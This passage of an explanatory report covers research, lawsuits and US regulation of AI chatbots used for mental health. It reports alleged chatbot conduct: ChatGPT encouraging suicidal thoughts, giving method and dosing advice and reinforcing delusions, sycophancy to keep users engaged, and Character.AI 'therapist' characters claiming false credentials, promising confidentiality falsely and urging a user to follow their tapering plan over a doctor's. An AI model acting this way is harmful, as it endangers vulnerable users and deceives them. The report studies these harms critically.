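| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested replies to written cases or standard prompts |
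| Weaker thinking and learning | 15 | Interviews, correlations and 3 experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 looked for correlations at a single point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | 6 were theoretical and 1 tested chatbots' replies |

The review identifies 22 types of risk and harm, from the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts to the misuse of private information for marketing. All 22 come from the 32 papers in the first row, which contain no new data. They are therefore harms that people have proposed, whether or not anyone has observed them. Thirteen papers mention data security, more than any other risk, but it may not be the most common harm among users.

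Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often the harms occur and how much they affect people. Tests of written cases show that a chatbot can give a bad answer, but a user may ignore it. Only two studies in the second row examined conversations between patients and chatbots, and the one survey in that group found little harmful content among regular users. The strongest evidence, which includes experiments, concerns people who perform worse after handing mental tasks to a chatbot, a problem that has more to do with essays and exams than with suicide or psychosis.

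The researchers deliberately left out papers about benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also did not assess the quality of the papers, and their agreement on which to include was only moderate.

### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Lawsuits contain some of the most detailed accounts of harm, but a complaint presents one side's version of events. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known case against OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They argue that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, failed in their duty to protect vulnerable users.

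OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms, that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This does not directly contradict the parents' main allegations, because a chatbot could repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still give dangerous information in other replies. A court would therefore need to consider the whole conversation.

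In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco judge ordered at the end of January that *Raine* and other California cases against OpenAI proceed together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

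The judge decided only that the cases have enough in common for one court to manage them. The cases were still pending in October 2026, and lawyers expected to add new ones. In its *Case Update*, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, traces the coordinated cases to GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode of April 2025.

The cases against Character.AI concern a companion chatbot that lets users talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense and sexualized relationship and had failed to respond properly when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025, the judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground so early in the proceedings.

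In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements left the constitutional question and the cause of the deaths undecided.

### Unlicensed medical advice and claims of safety

A suit from October 2026 instead claims that ChatGPT's medical advice broke California law. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes the suit, brought by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it in 2025.

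Rosenthal's account is still an allegation. A court might have to decide whether a program can practice medicine, and whether advice on one person's dose differs from the general information in a reference book. Rosenthal would also have to address reverse causation, because people often ask about psychiatric medication when they are already getting worse.

Two other 2026 lawsuits make similar claims about physical illness. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the other, in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

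State governments have begun to sue too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite suicides, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and treat sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

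The states may find their case easier to prove than the families. A family generally has to show that the chatbot contributed to a particular death, while a state that sues over misleading claims can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public. A win for the states would therefore not necessarily show that ChatGPT caused anyone's suicide.

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four of the other complaints. One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The last of the 13 complaints is a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

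Lawsuits could still produce better evidence than any outside researcher has had. Plaintiffs can ask a court to make a company hand over complete conversations, internal safety tests and warnings from staff. If the plaintiffs won at trial, the verdict would be a finding about one person and one version of a chatbot. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often chatbots harm people, because it also depends on how many families find the conversations and how many lawyers take their cases.

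### Benefits in ordinary use

In the Danish records, the researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots in ways that could help their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. The similar counts for possible benefit (32) and possible harm (38) don't show that the two are about equally common, because staff may have no reason to write down a helpful conversation that a patient mentions. A harmful conversation can also have far more serious consequences.

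*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article on chatbot safety, accepts that many of the benefits are real but warns that a minority of users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. This is compatible with the favorable ratings in surveys, since most people could find a chatbot mildly helpful while a few come to serious harm.

Taking a chatbot away can also hurt people. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, about losing their companion when the service shut down. The users compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate the companion in another program. Their grief could reflect real comfort from the chatbot as well as unhealthy dependence on it.

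Harms that chatbots prevent are even harder to count than harms they cause. If someone decides against suicide after talking to a chatbot, there is no death certificate or lawsuit, and often no medical note. Missing these benefits tends to make chatbots look worse in records of real use than they are, but the records also miss harms that nobody recognized, so the overall direction of the error is unknown.

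### Data that would give a rate of harm

Some of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. The worldwide rate is about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 81,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year, or more than 1,500 a week. Many of them would have used the chatbot shortly before they died. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year, but nobody could tell which from a count of lawsuits or news stories.

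To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot:

excess rate = (events among users / years of use) − (events in the comparison group / years of observation)

"Events" are clearly defined outcomes, such as hospital admissions for psychosis, and the years are added up across everyone in each group. Hospitals and death registries have records of the events. Companies know how long people used each version of a chatbot, and often their approximate age. Calculating the excess rate requires combining the two kinds of data, which would need strong privacy protections.

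Choosing a comparison group is the hardest part, because heavy users differ from other people in many ways. Companies could avoid this problem when they release a new model to a random selection of users first. If everyone in the test had agreed to let an independent body check their hospital records, researchers could compare admissions between users of the new model and users of the old one. This would measure the difference between the two models, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

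Such a test would have to be enormous. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users goes into the hospital for a psychiatric emergency in a given month, and that the new model raises this by a fifth, or 2 in 100,000. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d from a starting rate p, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.00002, n is about 3.9 million people per group. No clinical trial could recruit that many people, but the two groups together would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

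Clinicians could start collecting data on patients' chatbot use without the companies' help. In Psychiatric Times (2025), psychiatrists wrote that they knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of a German outpatient clinic, noted that there were still few estimates of how many patients use chatbots. The clinicians who treated the manic patient recommend asking people which chatbots they use, for what purpose and how often. If hospitals asked every psychiatric patient these questions, later searches of their records would not depend on who happened to mention ChatGPT.

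## What regulators require of mental health chatbots

Companies that sell medical devices must report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Most companies whose chatbots people use for mental health do not have to, because the FDA does not regulate those chatbots as medical devices. Millions of people can therefore use chatbots for their mental health even though the FDA has authorized none for that purpose. A product needs authorization only if it counts as a device, which depends largely on what the company says it is for.

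### How the FDA decides what counts as a device

In the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, agency staff explain the test. It amounts to four questions:

1. What does the maker intend the product to do? The FDA looks for the maker's "objective intent" in its advertising and labels, in the product's design and in how the maker distributes it.
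2. Does that purpose fit the legal definition of a device? The definition includes products intended to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease or other condition.
3. Does an exclusion apply? For example, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease.
4. Is the product risky enough to matter? The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk devices, a policy known as enforcement discretion. One example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients when their anxiety rises.

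General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the rules because their makers offer them for any topic rather than specifically for medical use. Insel told KFF Health News that, according to OpenAI engineers, 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people. In principle, the FDA could argue that a chatbot's design shows a medical purpose its maker doesn't advertise, but so far the agency has concentrated on products with medical claims.

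### One chatbot, two routes to market

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that asks people about their worries, helps them question anxious thoughts and suggests breathing exercises. The company could sell the same program in two ways.

| | "Helps you manage everyday stress" | "Treats generalized anxiety disorder" |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | General wellness | Treatment of a disorder |
| Legal status | Outside the device rules | Medical device |
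| FDA review before sale | None | Yes |
| Evidence the FDA requires | None | Usually a randomized controlled trial |
| Injury reports to the FDA | Voluntary | Mandatory for certain injuries |
| Who can get it | Anyone | Probably only patients with a prescription |

A company that claims its chatbot is a treatment faces one of three kinds of FDA review. In a 510(k) notification, the company shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a De Novo request. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA has authorized fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, including programs that deliver behavioral therapy without AI. The company could try to show that its chatbot is equivalent to one of those, but a program that composes its own replies is so different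 that a De Novo request seems more likely.

The FDA also expects stronger trials than most of those run on chatbots so far. People in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so the comparison group would typically get a sham app, which should match the real one in everything except the therapy, including time spent using it. The Therabot trial would not meet that standard because its comparison group was on a waiting list.

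A company might still choose this route because it wants insurers to pay for its product. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to favor FDA-cleared prescription programs and do not yet cover standalone conversational ones.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance for both products that need its review and products that don't. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page published by the app company Veisund, quotes the main passages. In the wellness guidance of 6 January, the FDA accepts claims about relaxation and stress but not a claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder. It also allows some claims that mention a disorder. For instance, a company can say that its software for tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". The company could therefore get quite close to a treatment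 claim without needing review.

The guidance on decision-support software, which the FDA last revised on 29 January, covers a different exclusion, for software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for each recommendation. A program that ranks depression treatments for a doctor without showing the studies behind the ranking is still a device. The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients, so a chatbot that tells members of the public which disorder they have would probably be a device.

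Products often mix the two kinds of claim. In March 2026, KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store, 15 of them listed as suitable for four-year-olds. Many had small print stating that they can't diagnose or treat disease. The name of one app, "OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat", suggests that it is intended for therapy, but its privacy policy states that it provides no medical advice, diagnosis or treatment.

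By the FDA's own count, cited in the briefing, none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it had authorized was for mental health. But the briefing classifies autism as a mental illness, and Moen found AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list. Those aids are tools for clinicians rather than chatbots, so GAO's narrower statement is still correct.

### What a Breakthrough designation confers

The accelerated-review status that GAO mentions matches the FDA's Breakthrough designation. A device can qualify if it might treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively than existing options. Its maker gets earlier and more frequent advice from FDA staff, and priority review of its application for authorization. The FDA can grant the designation before the maker finishes its main trial, but the device must still meet the usual standard for authorization.

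Woebot Health announced a designation in 2021 for a program to treat postpartum depression. Wysa announced one in 2022 for a chatbot for people with chronic pain as well as depression or anxiety. These may be the two unnamed companies in GAO's report, but others could fit its description. The FDA generally doesn't publish a designation before it authorizes the device, so the public has to rely on the company's announcement. Each designation covers only a particular product and use, but customers could easily assume that it applies to everything the company sells.

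### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency, met online on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency asked members to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It then asked about versions with less supervision and younger patients.

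| Version | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but has substantial risks and needs strong trials |
| Sold over the counter to adults with a diagnosis | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
| Sold over the counter to diagnose and treat depression | Much riskier; it would have to agree closely with clinicians' diagnoses |
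| Sold over the counter to diagnose and treat several conditions | The riskiest version for adults |
| For patients aged 21 or under | Large trials in young people and continuous oversight by a clinician; strong discomfort with any sale over the counter |

The later versions seem to have surprised the committee. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reported that members seemed shocked and were sometimes lost for words. Yet the third version is close to what many people already do when they describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot and ask for help.

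Members wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and to exclude few people, so that the participants resemble the patients who would use the device. They wanted researchers to measure everyday functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores, and to count how often the chatbot missed a safety problem. Counting these misses would require a large trial. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of crises, researchers would need to observe about 60 crises (3 / 0.05) with no misses. If 3% of participants had a crisis during the trial, the trial would need 2,000 people using the chatbot, more than nine times as many as the Therabot trial recruited in total.

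The committee wanted makers to monitor devices after they go on sale for declining performance, excessive use and gradual expansion into uses the FDA had not reviewed. Clinicians and patients would need a clear way to report harm. The label should say that the user is talking to an AI, explain what the device can't do, and give instructions for emergencies.

Updates make regulation harder because the FDA reviews one version of a product, while developers of language models release new ones every few months. A maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, including the tests each change must pass. Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether oversight could keep up. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research nonprofit, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate a constantly changing system, especially for an understaffed agency. Jacobson, Therabot's senior researcher,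 proposed that developers test their own systems continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to make companies open their models to independent researchers, who could run simulated crises on each version. This would add an outside check to Jacobson's proposal, which relies heavily on companies to find their own failures.

### What the FDA has done since the meeting

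In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot program called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer digital health devices without authorization while they collect evidence. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) explains that companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including some rules for studies of unauthorized devices. According to the FDA's announcement, the agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The exemption applies only to care under ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for improvements in patients' health, according to the FDA's answers to common questions.

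One of the companies the FDA chose for its pilot is Limbic, whose service Unpacked uses a voice AI to hold 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Clinicians oversee the treatment, and patients must have clinically significant depression or anxiety. Limbic and another behavioral health company, Sondermind, brought the number of participants in the pilot to four, according to MedTech Dive.

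This is compatible with GAO's statement that the FDA has authorized no chatbot, because Unpacked isn't authorized either. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics, argues that the FDA has in effect agreed that Unpacked has enough clinical evidence to be marketed. But agreeing not to enforce a requirement is different from finding that a product meets it. Limbic still has to apply for authorization if it wants to sell Unpacked as a treatment outside the pilot.

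On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions for the public, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The FDA states on the paper's page that the paper is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy.

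The FDA's main idea is to judge risk by how much the software does on its own and how serious a mistake would be. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would rank low on both, while one that decides whether a suicidal user needs an ambulance would rank high. Products for patients may also need tighter controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognize a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

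The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a large gap in the FDA's discussion paper, which does not explain which uses of generative AI make a product a medical device. The discussion paper therefore does little to clarify the status of wellness chatbots. Covington also describes a proposal under which a model's developer could voluntarily file technical information with the FDA, and companies that build products on the model could refer to it in their own applications. Those companies would still have to test the finished product.

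The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterward. Rare harms are a good reason to consider this, since an ordinary trial is too small to detect them. But it could expose the first users to harms that a better trial might have found. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had told the advisory committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

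Final rules may be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington. The agency received hundreds of comments on the new paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). Separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments is on the agency's agenda but has no publication date (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*).

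### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Some chatbots claim to be therapists even though their makers forbid it. In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, where users can create characters for others to talk to. Hengesbach works for U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Winters for the Consumer Federation of America, both consumer groups. A tester, posing as someone taking an antidepressant, had an open-ended conversation with each character.

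At first, the characters discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Later, two of them supported the user in tapering off the drug under the chatbot's supervision and wrote a personal tapering schedule, and one of these urged the user to follow its plan instead of the doctor's advice. The characters also encouraged the user's distrust of professionals, with one writing, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

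Hengesbach and Winters warn that chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications. Character.AI's characters may also claim to be human and describe an invented past. All five characters tested promised confidentiality when asked, although the company's terms allow it to share user data with third parties. A therapist could lose their license for breaking such a promise, but that penalty doesn't apply to chatbots because they aren't licensed.

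The test covered five characters on one platform, so it can't show how common such behavior is. But Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, and the testers found them easily, which shows that a written policy offers little protection if the company doesn't enforce it. FDA review would not solve this problem either, because the company offers its service as entertainment. Laws against deception and unlicensed practice are a more direct remedy.

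### State laws

States license therapists, so they can regulate who provides therapy even when the FDA doesn't treat a chatbot as a medical device. States took several approaches in the laws they passed in 2025.

| State | What it controls | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy by AI | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not conduct it or make treatment decisions on its own |
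| Nevada | Therapy by AI | Companies may not offer AI as a provider of professional mental health care |
| Utah | Disclosure and data | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' identifiable health information |
| New York | Crisis protocols | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users that they are not human |
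| California | Crisis protocols and credentials | Companion chatbots must have a published procedure for suicidal users, and a separate law bars AI from implying that it has a health care license |

The stress chatbot in the earlier example could avoid FDA review and still face very different rules from state to state. In Utah, it could operate if it disclosed that it was an AI and protected users' data. In Illinois, it could probably offer breathing exercises, but not a conversation that amounted to therapy, even with a disclaimer. That boundary is hard to draw because self-help books and cognitive behavioral therapy both routinely help people question anxious thoughts.

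Definitions also determine whether general-purpose chatbots have to comply. Utah's law is aimed at chatbots that offer something like therapy. California's definition of a companion depends more on what a chatbot can do, such as meeting a person's social needs over many conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose products. The Virginia commission JCOTS favors the broader approach. It concluded that there is little policy reason to separate companions from other chatbots people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. In records of real use, many of the reported delusional spirals began with practical tasks on a general-purpose chatbot, which supports the commission's conclusion.

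More than 30 states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Most addressed emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors. Virginia sent its two bills to JCOTS for study, and the commission recommended reintroducing legislation. It advised lawmakers to regulate design features instead of content and to require companies to disclose more about safety. It also proposed that the legislature review the effects of any law it passes, which is sensible because nobody has tested the policies.

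### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes federal bills that would require many of the same safeguards as the state laws, such as labels, crisis resources and reminders to take breaks. Some would require companies to verify users' ages or would bar minors from companion chatbots. All the bills were still proposals when the report came out in August 2026. One, the CHAT Act, would define a companion chatbot as one whose "primary purpose" is to simulate emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. That wording would probably exclude ChatGPT, even though far more people use it than any therapy app.

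The American Medical Association (AMA) has also asked for federal action. Open Minds' *The AMA Urges Congress To Establish Safeguards For AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the AMA wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups on AI and digital health. The AMA cited privacy breaches and replies that encouraged self-harm, but acknowledged that chatbots could widen access to mental health resources.

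Congress and the White House have also considered limiting state regulation of AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discouraged states from passing AI laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the Justice Department can challenge them in court. The order made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. This may have left adults with less protection, though JCOTS found documented harms among both adults and minors.

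The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, can act without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device. If a company advertises a licensed therapist but provides a language model, the FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone's depression got worse to show deception. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders collect information but impose no penalties.

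The FTC's powers work better against false credentials than against bad advice. A promise of confidentiality is either true or false, but a company could describe its chatbot accurately even if it handles crises badly. Claims on Character.AI are also harder to pursue than ordinary advertising because users write many of the characters and the model generates their replies. Hengesbach and Winters want lawmakers to prohibit chatbots that misrepresent their licensure, experience or privacy protections. Such a ban would make the company more clearly responsible.

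### Stricter rules and access to help

At the advisory meeting, Zuckerman argued for stricter rules because people can move between wellness and illness. Someone may download an app for everyday stress and become suicidal a month later, but the app's legal status stays the same. Zuckerman also doubted that warnings would help, since patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed advice to seek it. JCOTS points to social media, where companies' voluntary commitments largely failed to prevent harm and legislators waited too long for conclusive evidence.

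People who worry about access point to the cost of compliance. The chief executive of a small software company told the committee that firms like theirs face significant regulatory and financial hurdles, and asked for lower fees and clearer evidence requirements. Woebot Health closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of wellness products. Both Hull and Darcy had a commercial interest in lighter rules, though the costs may still be real.

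The rules can also push people toward less suitable products. A company needs FDA authorization if it tests its chatbot on depressed patients and advertises the result, but not if it tests nothing and promises stress relief. A state ban on AI therapy may remove specialized programs and leave residents with general-purpose chatbots. Jacobson warned the committee against rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, partly because many patients have more than one disorder. Jacobson wanted the FDA to support purpose-built systems with crisis procedures and human oversight.

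This is a good argument against regulating only the companies that make medical claims, but a weaker one against regulation in general. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, have a crisis procedure and be truthful about credentials would take help away from very few people. Bans on AI therapy and on use by minors would do more harm, and how much depends on what those users would do instead. They might see a therapist, turn to another chatbot or get no help.

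Authorization could make it harder for injured users to get compensation, because companies might use it as a defense in court, as Abrams warned. The concern has some basis. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval of a device blocks many injury claims under state law. Courts have given less protection to devices cleared through a 510(k), so a chatbot's route to market could affect its users' legal rights as well as the evidence behind the product.
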